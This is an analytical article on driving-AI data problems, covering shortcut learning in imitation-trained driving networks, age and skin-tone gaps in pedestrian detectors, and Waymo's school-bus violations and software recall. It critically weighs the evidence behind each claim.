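The team built a benchmark, NoCrash, in which a car must reach its destination within a time limit. A collision ends the trip as a failure, but running a red light does not. The car drives each of 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. All the training data came from one town with 2.9 km of road, in four kinds of weather. The tests add a second town and two new kinds of weather.

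The team kept 100 of the more than 400 hours of recordings and trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for 10 hours of training data and then for 100.

| | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 97.3 → 96.3 | 83.3 → 87.3 | 42.7 → 41.7 |
| New weather | 98.7 → 98.7 | 77.3 → 80.0 | 47.3 → 38.0 |
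| New town | 66.0 → 72.3 | 49.7 → 49.0 | 23.0 → 21.0 |
| New town and new weather | 90.7 → 55.3 | 56.7 → 42.7 | 24.7 → 12.7 |

Ten times the data raised the success rate in three of the twelve cells and lowered it in eight, though three of those drops were one percentage point or less. The largest drop was in the empty town with everything new, where the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42% while collisions fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28% and collisions also fell, so a team that counted only collisions would have preferred the 100-hour network.

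A car can also run out of time because it is slow or lost, so the researchers separately counted the trips on which the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before the timeout. Their plots show that the share of such trips grows with the amount of training data.

The fraction above stays the same, so it doesn't explain the growth. Codevilla and colleagues blame overfitting to data that lacks variety. Even at an average of 10 km/h, 100 hours of driving would cover the town's roads about 345 times. In the familiar town and weather, the 10-hour network ran 47% of red lights and the 100-hour network ran 27%. In a new town and new weather, they ran 64% and 78%. Perhaps the 100-hour network learned to recognise particular lights in particular streets, and elsewhere had little to rely on except its speed.

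The comparison has weaknesses. The table averages three runs of the benchmark, apparently with only one trained network for each amount of data. The researchers report that retraining with a different random seed leads to a variation of 4% in the empty town and 38% in dense traffic, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The 90.7% is also odd, because the same network had a success rate of only 66% in the new town when the weather was familiar. Among networks without the usual preliminary training on ImageNet, those trained on 100 hours of data had the highest success rates, although networks with that preliminary training did better on less data.

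### Four ways to break the correlation

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the general problem, which it called causal misidentification, but tested its solution only in simpler artificial settings. Later work offers several practical remedies.

One approach is to give the counterexamples more weight. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that gives extra weight to the frames in which the recorded driver's action changes. At the red light above, a weight of 199 on the moving-off frame would make the shortcut wrong half the time in the weighted data, so the network would need to use the light's colour. However, training would then penalise failing to move off 199 times as heavily as moving off too early, so a network uncertain of the colour would tend to go.

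A team can also alter the inputs. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) reports a case in which researchers withheld the car's past positions in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

The third remedy adds a training objective. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses a second network to detect traces of the driver's previous action in the driving network's internal values, and trains the driving network to remove them. Codevilla and colleagues tested a simpler objective. Their network has an extra output trained to estimate the car's speed from the image alone. This output shares its image-processing layers with the controls, so those layers have to pick up visual cues related to speed, such as free road, bends and traffic lights.

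With 10 hours of data, the extra output raised the success rate in the new town and new weather from 66% to 90% when the town was empty, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 14 points, but that holds only for the familiar town and weather. The researchers still saw cars fail to restart. The 100-hour network that timed out on 42% of its trips also had the extra output, so the extra output did not offset whatever effect the additional data had.

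The last option is to collect corrective data while the network drives, which is called DAgger (dataset aggregation). An expert supplies the right action for the situations the network gets into, and the team adds these examples to the training data. If the car sits at a green light for ten seconds, the expert's corrections provide 100 frames of a stationary car that ought to accelerate. It would take a hundred ordinary stops to get as many. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) also constructs corrections for the moments before the expert takes over, when the mistake is still developing. DAgger requires letting a flawed network drive, which is much easier in a simulator than on a road.

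Adding the speed output does not change the dataset. Inspecting the data alone therefore cannot show whether a correlation in it will do harm, because that also depends on the training method.

### Could enough data make curation unnecessary?

A hundred hours of driving in one small town is a poor test of how much more data can help, because advocates of scale mean data from many cities, seasons and drivers. If the upright objects on one street all happen to be people, the next street will have dustbins, and each new street weakens the correlation even if nobody has noticed it.

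Larger datasets also contain more rare events. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time. At that rate, 8,192 hours of driving would contain at most two and a half hours of them, and 447,000 hours would contain up to 134.

Finally, staying stopped whenever the car is stopped is not the best solution even on the training data, because it fails on the frame in which the car pulls away. A network that recognises a green light gets that frame right too, so a large enough network with enough examples should learn to use the light. Codevilla and colleagues found some evidence for this. A small eight-layer network mostly learned to imitate the stretches when the recorded car stood still, while a larger one learned more of the driving.

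Diluting a correlation with more data works best when the correlation comes from where and when a team collected its data. The stopped car is harder to fix this way, because stationary cars mostly stay stationary in every city. Data from more cities would show more varied ways of starting to move, but cars would still stay stopped about as often. The remaining argument for more data is that a capable network eventually learns the exceptions.

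The most impressive evidence for scale comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of manual driving to train networks of up to 118 million weights. When the networks drove in a simulator, the number of failed scenarios fell as a power law of the computing power used for training. The researchers estimated that the best use of ten times the computing power is a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. Because they enlarged the networks and the data together, the result does not show what more data alone would achieve.

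Waymo also curated its data, removing duplicates and filtering the recordings to keep them "valid, interesting and diverse". The networks received the positions of road users and the states of traffic lights from a perception system, so they never had to find a light in an image. A car that refused to move off would count as a failure, because one criterion for failure was making much less progress than the human driver. But the researchers also tuned each network's preference for progress so that driving too far and not far enough were about equally balanced across networks, which could have hidden some of the tendency to stay stopped.

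The returns look much smaller in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at NVIDIA, trained networks on camera images from between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving in more than ten countries. The networks predicted the car's path over the next three seconds, and the error was the distance between the predicted and actual end points. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. The team estimated by extrapolation that reducing it by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000, though its earlier extrapolations had mostly been too optimistic. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result.

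When these networks drove on a simulated motorway with little traffic, the distance between failures stopped improving at 256 hours of training data and stayed at around one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to situations missing from the recordings, and suggest using DAgger. They had also left the car's past movements out of the input, because a network can use these as a shortcut to predict the car's future movements, but they kept its current speed. This design choice addressed the shortcut without relying on more data.

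Holtz and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics found no such plateau. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), their network's success rate on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, rose from 55.3% to 72.7% when they added 8,000 generated scenarios. It also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which the version with less data could not do. This result supports adding more data, but the added scenarios were not ordinary traffic. The team sampled them uniformly from a generated set, and its original data already repeated routes with rare events more often than other routes.

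None of these three studies compares random data with the same amount of selected data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study that does. In it, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than sampling at random. This agrees with Waymo's results on selecting rare vehicles for labelling.

### What the averages cover

Waymo's simulator result is a single count of failures. The study reports separate results for pedestrians and cyclists when it measures how well the networks predict movement, but gives no failure count for encounters with them. NVIDIA's study reports the error for each type of manoeuvre. With 8,192 hours of data, it was 0.88 metres for keeping in lane, 1.54 for changing lanes and 1.73 for turning. Since 91.8% of the data is lane keeping, the overall error of 0.91 metres is a poor guide to the error in turns.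 There are no separate results for night, snow or dangerous situations.

Holtz and colleagues break down the results by skill, such as merging and giving way, and list the causes of failure. Red-light violations account for 19% of the failed runs, or about 5% of all runs. In one of these runs, the car stopped for pedestrians and then drove through the red light once they had crossed, which the researchers take as a sign of causal confusion.

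*OpenLongTail* (2026), which tests ways of generating training data for rare events, shows that an average collision rate can hide differences between types of scene. Two of its configurations had an average rate of 5.6%, but the rate was 12.5% at complex intersections and zero with cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks. The 12.5% could be one collision in eight scenes, so the zeros may be based on very few scenes.

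### Speed shortcuts in current models

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), by researchers at Bosch and the University of Lübeck, tested how well a driving network performs without current camera images. Given only the car's speed, acceleration and route command, the network scored 72.9 on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded traffic, compared with 93.7 with cameras. When the researchers added stored image features from earlier drives at the same place, the score rose to 91.1, although the network had no view of the current traffic.

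NAVSIM makes this possible because each plan covers only four seconds. In most of the stops at a red light or before a crosswalk that the researchers examined, the recorded car was already braking at the start, and the network kept braking. This is the same stopped-car correlation, but here it leads to a good score.

On Bench2Drive the car starts from a standstill and drives the whole route, so its initial speed gives the network no information. The success rate was 30.5% with cameras, 9.5% with stored features and 2.4% with neither. A high NAVSIM score is no evidence that a network uses its cameras, although the network with cameras may well use them there too. Developers who choose between networks by that score could therefore pick one that relies on the car's speed.

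Shortcuts can also involve the images. Holtz and colleagues found that their planner attended to distant and irrelevant parts of its internal map of the surroundings. Reducing that map from 10,000 cells to 375 raised the success rate from 36.4% to 57.4%. The error on recorded driving fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so an evaluation on recordings alone would have missed nearly all of this improvement. Even hiding the outer strips of the map during the test, without retraining, raised the success rate to 41.4%.

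*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) directly tested whether vision-language models rely on speed when answering questions about driving scenes. Given the car's true speed, one model scored 82% on a task about current speed. When the researchers supplied a false speed, the models scored below random guessing, so they followed the number even where the images contradicted it. Developers can run a similar test on a driving network with existing recordings. They take images of a green light and a clear road, set the speed input to zero, and check whether the network accelerates.

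## Missed children and dark-skinned pedestrians: is under-sampling the cause?

Developers can test whether a driving network uses speed as a shortcut by changing the speed input while keeping the images the same. It is harder to change only one characteristic of a pedestrian. Children are shorter than adults, run and bend down more often, and appear in fewer images. If a detector misses more children than adults, any of these differences could be the reason, and adding images of children would not necessarily help with all of them.

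### Eight detectors and 591 children

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight ready-made detectors on 8,311 street images. Four recognise many kinds of object (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four specialise in pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). The images come from CityPersons, from daytime and night-time parts of EuroCity Persons, and from BDD100K, a driving dataset from New York and the San Francisco area. Two annotators labelled 16,070 pedestrians as male or female and 20,115 as adult or child, and a third person settled their disagreements. The team left out anyone shorter than 50 pixels or more than slightly occluded. For skin tone, they used existing labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K.

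The table gives the share of each group that the detectors missed, in per cent.

| | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 23.75 | 43.89 | 20.32 | 21.52 | 30.15 | 29.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24 | 26.06 | 3.80 | 4.13 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| CSP | 37.74 | 50.42 | 33.49 | 35.25 | 61.38 | 64.77 |

The gap in miss rate between children and adults averages 20.14 percentage points. It was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it is not limited to one network. The average understates the gap for the better detectors. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed children five times as often as adults. CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, 12.68 points, but it missed half of all children, so a team that chose it for equal treatment would have picked a worse detector for children.

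The paper's title and some of its conclusions changed between versions. It first appeared in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. By the third version, in April 2024, the title was *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), and the revised figures do not support the original title. On average the detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, by 0.44 points, and the three significant differences were all in that direction. An intermediate version concluded that low contrast makes detection less fair to children and women. The latest version shows no steady trend, with an age gap of 18.3 points at the lowest of three contrast levels, 21.1 at the middle one and 18.1 at the highest.

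### Skin tone and the size of the test set

An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), had found a disadvantage for people with darker skin. The researchers divided people in BDD100K into lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) and darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how easily it burns in the sun. They tested eight detectors already trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs. They calculated average precision (AP) twice, first counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the labelled one by at least 50%, the usual threshold, and then requiring 75%.

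| BDD100K images | People, lighter / darker | AP at 50% overlap | AP at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 387 / 100 | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Validation set, without occluded people | not given | 94.9 / 94.8 | 74.6 / 62.1 |
| Training set | 2,724 / 789 | 90.7 / 93.2 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| Training set, without occluded people | 1,855 / 570 | 94.6 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 65.1 |

In the validation set, the 11-point gap at the strict overlap threshold remained after the team removed occluded people. At the usual threshold there was almost no gap. The detectors apparently found darker-skinned people about as reliably as lighter-skinned people but placed the boxes less accurately. This is a different fault from missing people, though it can matter when a car has to distinguish somebody on the kerb from somebody in the road.

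Even the difference in placement may be mostly chance. Wilson and colleagues put the margin of error for a group of 100 at 17 points, and estimate that confirming a five-point gap would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. BDD100K's training images, which these detectors were not trained on, contain seven times as many labelled people as the validation set. On those images, the gap vanished when everyone was included and was 3.5 points when occluded people were excluded. According to the main text, the disparity persists on the larger set, but that is true only for the last row of the table.

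Li and colleagues used the skin-tone labels for those same 2,724 and 789 people, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Neither is good evidence that detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often. They do not rule it out either, because the labels include only people whose boxes cover at least 10,000 pixels, for example 155 pixels tall and 65 wide. Annotators could not agree on the skin tone of smaller figures, which detectors miss most.

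Darkness does not rescue the original claim. At night, Wilson and colleagues measured a *higher* AP for darker-skinned people, though from only 15 of them, and Li and colleagues measured a lower miss rate, 44.0% against 47.2%. (A later paper on pedestrian detection cites Wilson and colleagues for lower precision on darker skin in low light, which is the reverse of their night-time result.)

### Size, light, occlusion and labels

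The age gap is much better established than its cause. Li and colleagues attribute it to size, because children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. That similarity does not show how much of the gap is due to size. Measuring this would require comparing children and adults of the same height in the image.

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) tested only people who were close to the camera and mostly visible. This reduces the effect of size but doesn't remove it, because children are still shorter than adults. Of 33 detectors, 27 missed children more often than adults, on average 1.3 times as often. But only 7% of the 589 people, or about 41, were children, nearly all the detectors used older, hand-designed methods, and the photographs were not taken from cars.

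Comparing people who appear equally tall in the image would isolate one cause, but the car still has to deal with the combined effect of all the causes. At 25 metres, a child 1.10 metres tall looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at about 40 metres. A detector that treats the two figures alike would still have to be about 15 metres closer to detect the child than to detect the adult.

The evidence on light and weather is thin because it depends on very few children. The average age gap grows from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night, but the night-time percentages correspond to only 71 children, so each detector's miss rate has a margin of error of up to 12 points either way. In rain, the miss rates for children are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of 20. The latest version of the paper suggests that rain may reduce bias, since three of the four specialised detectors no longer show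 a statistically significant age gap. However, all four still missed children more often than adults in rain, by 12 to 30 points, and 20 children are too few to establish most of these gaps.

The night-time result for women is firmer. By day the detectors missed men and women equally often, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and all eight detectors did worse on women. If women were scarce throughout the training data, we would expect a gap by day too. The night-time gap could instead come from a shortage of training images of women at night, or from women wearing darker clothes or appearing smaller than men.

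Occlusion probably adds to a child's disadvantage, because a parked car that hides an adult up to the knees may hide a small child up to the waist. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons with individual joint labels. Miss rates rose more when the lower body was hidden than when the upper body or head was. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher when the left knee was hidden and about 4 points higher when the left eye was hidden.

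Labeling errors are another possible cause. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues improved a detector by correcting only a small portion of its training annotations (*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, 2016). If annotators overlook children more often than adults, correcting the labels could narrow the age gap without new images. A team could check this by having a second group of annotators relabel a sample and counting how many children and how many adults the first group missed.

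### How to test for under-sampling

None of these comparisons changes the training data. To show that a shortage of children causes the gap, a team has to retrain the detector with a different number or weight of children in the data and keep everything else as constant as possible. Suppose the original data contains 500 children. The team could train the same network on several altered versions of the data and compare each resulting detector with the one trained on the original.

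| Change to the training data | What fewer missed children would suggest |
|---|---|
| Count each of the 500 children four times | Training gave children too little weight |
| Replace 1,500 adults with 1,500 new children | Too little weight, too little variety, or both |
| Replace 1,500 adults with other adults who look as small as children | The data lacked small figures rather than children |
| Correct the labels | Annotators had overlooked children |

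The new children should match the old ones in size, lighting and occlusion. Otherwise the second version might succeed only because its children stand closer to the camera. Every version needs several training runs with different random seeds, and a test on other children in other streets. If none of the changes helps, the more likely explanation is that the image contains too little information about a small figure, or that the network's design cannot use the information that is there.

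A team without more images of children can reverse the experiment by cutting the number of adults in the training data to 500. If the detector then misses adults as often as children of the same height, scarcity is enough to explain the gap. Brandão points out that privacy rules and laws on photographing children may prevent a team from collecting more images of them, and this version avoids that problem.

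Li and colleagues varied the proportions of adults and children in the test data, not the training data. They discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap in miss rate between adults and children barely changed. This is expected, because the detectors stayed the same and a random fifth of the adults has about the same miss rate as all of them.

Brandão's results are weak evidence that training data matters. The 21 detectors trained only on INRIA, which also supplied the test images, missed children 1.24 times as often as adults. For the six trained on both INRIA and Caltech, a driving dataset, the ratio was 1.71. The detectors also differed in design, so training data may not explain the difference.

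### What extra weight achieved

Wilson and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment in the table, for skin tone instead of age. They wanted to separate two effects that people lump together as "too little data": a network has less to learn from when a group is small, and the training procedure also cares less about that group, because each example adds equally to the loss. They retrained a Faster R-CNN on BDD100K with a loss that amounts to

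$$L=\sum_{i\notin D}\ell_i+\alpha\sum_{i\in D}\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $D$ is the set of people with darker skin. With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary training. Since the data has 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, $\alpha=3$ gives the two groups nearly equal influence. The figures are AP at 75% overlap, averaged over ten training runs.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
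|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Detection improved for both groups, but the gap between them hardly narrowed. The results for darker skin varied by two or three points between runs, so the narrowing could be chance. The researchers cautiously conclude that reweighting may help one group without hurting the other. Oddly, though, extra weight on darker-skinned people helped lighter-skinned people almost as much. Perhaps extra weight on *any* pedestrians makes the network better at finding people. The team could have tested this by giving the same weight to 789 lighter-skinned people chosen at random. The experiment offers little evidence that low weight causes the gap, and none of its versions added new people.

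Giving one group extra weight in training can worsen a network's results for others. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a network that estimates people's ages from images, which is a different task from detecting people. When the team showed it children ten times as often during training, its results for adults deteriorated faster than those for children improved, and the team abandoned the approach. Training on children alone worked better, although it first appeared to fail because the validation software was still scoring the network on people of all ages.

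A pedestrian detector cannot specialise in the same way, because it has to find a person before the car can estimate their age. A car could run a second detector for small figures, but this would require more computing and probably produce more false positives.

### Wheelchair users and other unlabelled groups

Hardly any driving dataset identifies wheelchair users. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a new dataset of people with mobility aids, notes that widely used driving datasets put pedestrians with and without such aids in one class. Wheelchair users may be in the images, but nobody can count them or calculate their miss rate. Existing datasets that do label them often show settings other than roads. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), one has over 17,000 images, all from indoor settings such as hospitals, and another has 5,819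 images.

*No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic lights that adapt to slow pedestrians, found no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users in JAAD, PIE or Caltech. The project therefore fine-tuned five detectors on BGVP, a dataset made for these groups. The informative test of under-sampling compares how well each detector finds the same wheelchair users before and after fine-tuning, and checks that it still finds everyone else.

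The class labels also need careful definition. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022), which introduced BGVP, counts everyone from 1 to 16 as a child, while Brandão stops at puberty. BGVP also puts people with a physical disability in the disability class at any age, so a child in a wheelchair is not counted as a child. A dataset could therefore meet its quotas for both classes without including any children in wheelchairs.

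Image counts can also mislead because wheelchairs differ so much in frame, propulsion and appearance. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) assembled 467 test images in 192 capture groups. Networks trained on other images classified the wheelchairs well in clear pictures but did worse under strong blur. The classification was meant to help a vehicle adapt to its passenger, so the results do not show whether a car would detect the same person in the road. They do suggest that adding varied wheelchairs to the training data is not enough if all the photographs are sharp.

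Data on e-scooter riders has a similar viewpoint problem. *MicroVision* (Rasch, 2026) provides labelled images of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders, along with detectors that reach a mean AP of up to 72.3% on unseen images. The images show the road from a vulnerable road user's viewpoint, not a car's, so a team that added them to a car's training data would still have to measure the effect on images taken from a car.

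### Natural frequency, equal counts or weighting by harm

A common group can be harder to detect than a rare one. In the images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, 75% of pedestrians had straight elbows, and the detectors were biased against them. The detectors also had trouble with people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, although they slightly outnumber people seen from behind. These counts describe the test images, and the training data may have differed. Still, they make it doubtful that frequency alone determines who is missed.

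An invented example shows what this means for a data target. Suppose the miss rate for group $g$ falls with the number of training examples $n_g$ as

$$m_g=b_g+\frac{k_g}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $b_g$ is the part that no amount of data removes. For adults, let $b=3\%$ and $k=2$. Children are harder, with $b=8\%$ and $k=4$. The team can afford 20,000 examples, and 3% of the pedestrians the car meets are children, about the share in Li and colleagues' age labels.

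If $e_g$ is a group's share of encounters and $h_g$ the harm the team assigns to one miss, the total harm $\sum_g e_g h_g m_g$ is lowest when $n_g$ is proportional to $(e_g h_g k_g)^{2/3}$. Two rows of the table use this rule, the first with every miss equally harmful and the second with a missed child five times as harmful as a missed adult.

| Target | Children in the data | Children missed | Adults missed | Missed per 1,000 pedestrians |
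|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 600 | 24.3% | 4.4% | 50.3 |
| Least harm, all misses equal | 2,705 | 15.7% | 4.5% | 48.6 |
| Least harm, children count five times | 6,276 | 13.0% | 4.7% | 49.6 |
| Equal counts | 10,000 | 12.0% | 5.0% | 52.1 |

Natural frequency suits a test set meant to estimate how often the car will miss a person in ordinary traffic. But training data that matches the street's proportions exactly still leaves a quarter of the children undetected here. Even a team that cares only about the total number of misses should collect more than four times as many children, because adding a 601st child to the data improves detection far more than adding a 19,401st adult.

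The crossing paper calls for "comparable representation", which could mean equal numbers of training examples from each group. Equal counts do not equalise the miss rates, because children remain harder to detect. They also leave more pedestrians undetected in total than sampling each group at its natural frequency. With dozens of groups, equal counts become unworkable because most of the budget would go to people the car seldom meets.

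Weighting by harm comes closest to what a safety engineer wants, but somebody has to choose the weights. Brandão points out that, under many ethical theories, children would get extra protection. Crash statistics seem more neutral, but the share of young people in them depends on whether a team counts deaths or collisions, as in SMIRK's case. They also record whom human drivers hit, and a network may miss different people. A better weight would combine how often people in a group step into the car's path, how late the car can still stop, and how badly a collision would injure them. It would differ between a motorway and a street outside a school.

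In the example, the miss rate for children stays at 8% or higher whatever the target. If a team finds a similar limit in its own retraining experiments, it can stop ordering images of children and spend the money on a sharper camera or a second sensor, or have the car drive more slowly past parked cars.

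## Waymo and stopped school buses: correcting a failure found on the road

Li and colleagues studied missed detections of children in stored photographs, where a miss harms nobody. Developers discover other failures only once a system is in service, and have to correct them while their cars keep driving. Waymo has had to do this since autumn 2025, because some of its robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

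A stopped school bus in the United States flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers in Texas must then stop and wait until the bus moves again. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the Austin school district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016 to record drivers who don't, and it mails a citation to the vehicle's owner.

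### From the first violations to a second federal investigation

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that Austin's cameras recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November. On 22 September, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children getting off. A media report about this led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

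Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the company's engineers identified a fault in October while analysing a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release cycle, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

In a letter of 20 November, the school district, Austin ISD (2025), demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district counted five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had written to it about the software. Another news report, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, dates the five to after 17 November, but the last of the 19 recorded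 violations was on 14 November. All five therefore happened during the rollout, perhaps in cars that did not yet have the correction, so they are weak evidence that the correction failed.

The rollout cannot excuse the violations that followed. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing while pupils got on, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The district's police chief told the broadcaster that Waymo had refused to suspend its service. A week earlier, the head of NHTSA's defects office had emailed the company to ask whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced one on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. It covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software.

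FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January 2026, which brought the total to 24. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) mentions another incident on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* adds one on 25 March. These bring the Austin total to at least 26 violations, seven of them after the rollout.

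On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the correction inadequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the rollout was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

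### Two cars, seven buses and four hours

School Transportation News reports that in early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for recording. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo confirmed to FOX 7 Austin that they had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". The district says two or three more violations followed, which fits the dates of 11, 13 and 19 December.

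If the cars had trouble reading the signals on some buses, this would be the obvious way to fill a gap in the training data. But the variety was limited. At ten images a second, one camera on each car would have recorded 288,000 images in four hours, all of the same seven buses in one car park.

Neither side has explained in these reports what happened to the recordings. Waymo may have trained a network on them, used them as a test set, or just had engineers look at them. The violations later in December do not show that the data was useless, because labelling, retraining and testing take time. Even the November correction, which Waymo treated as urgent, took 18 days to reach the last car after the decision. The car that passed a bus on 11 December was therefore probably not running software trained on the new recordings. Any benefit would have come later, mixed with the effects of Waymo's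 other changes.

### Which part failed?

In its recall report, Waymo attributes the failure to the software's decision to move. The software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The correction gives waiting for the bus priority over getting out of its way.

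According to this account, the car was already yielding to the bus, so a better detector would not have helped. Training data could still have contributed to the failure, because developers often use trained networks for prediction, as Waymo did in its scaling study. A network trained on few examples of buses waiting with their lights flashing might wrongly predict that one would pull away. But Waymo does not mention training data in the recall report or say whether the new prediction method was a trained network.

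The explanation also covers only some of the violations. Waymo attributes 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's cameras had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven had another cause or had not been linked to the fault by Waymo. NewsNation reports that some of the videos show cars that never stopped for the bus, whereas the fault concerns cars that stopped and then moved off too soon. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. The new prediction method cannot have caused any that happened before the August release.

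Waymo gave reporters a different reason for the Atlanta incident of 22 September, saying that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the car could not see its flashing lights or stop sign. More training data would not have made these visible, but NHTSA's description mentions other clues on the car's side of the bus, including children getting off and a crossing arm, which swings out from the front bumper to keep them clear of the bus. A network could learn to recognise a loading bus from these clues, so more data might have helped.

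In the 12 January incident, a human remote assistance agent made the mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of an undivided road, in clear daylight. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and after a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

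It is unclear from the account whether the software asked because it was unsure about the signals or because it always asks in such situations. It is also unclear what the agent could see. If Waymo used its agents' answers as labels, this answer would also have added a wrong label to the training data.

Neither the recall report nor the NTSB's preliminary account explains the other violations after the rollout. Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which NHTSA sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, asks for the reasoning behind each car's decision, the role of remote assistance, and the method for detecting and classifying stopped buses. None of its twelve requests asks directly what the networks were trained on or what data Waymo has added since. A company can also ask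 NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. Readers of the public files therefore cannot check whether better training data was part of the correction.

### What would show that the correction worked

The recall itself provides little evidence. Waymo reports that it validated the new software and installed it in every car, but the report contains no test results. The filing of 10 December also does not mention the violation of 1 December.

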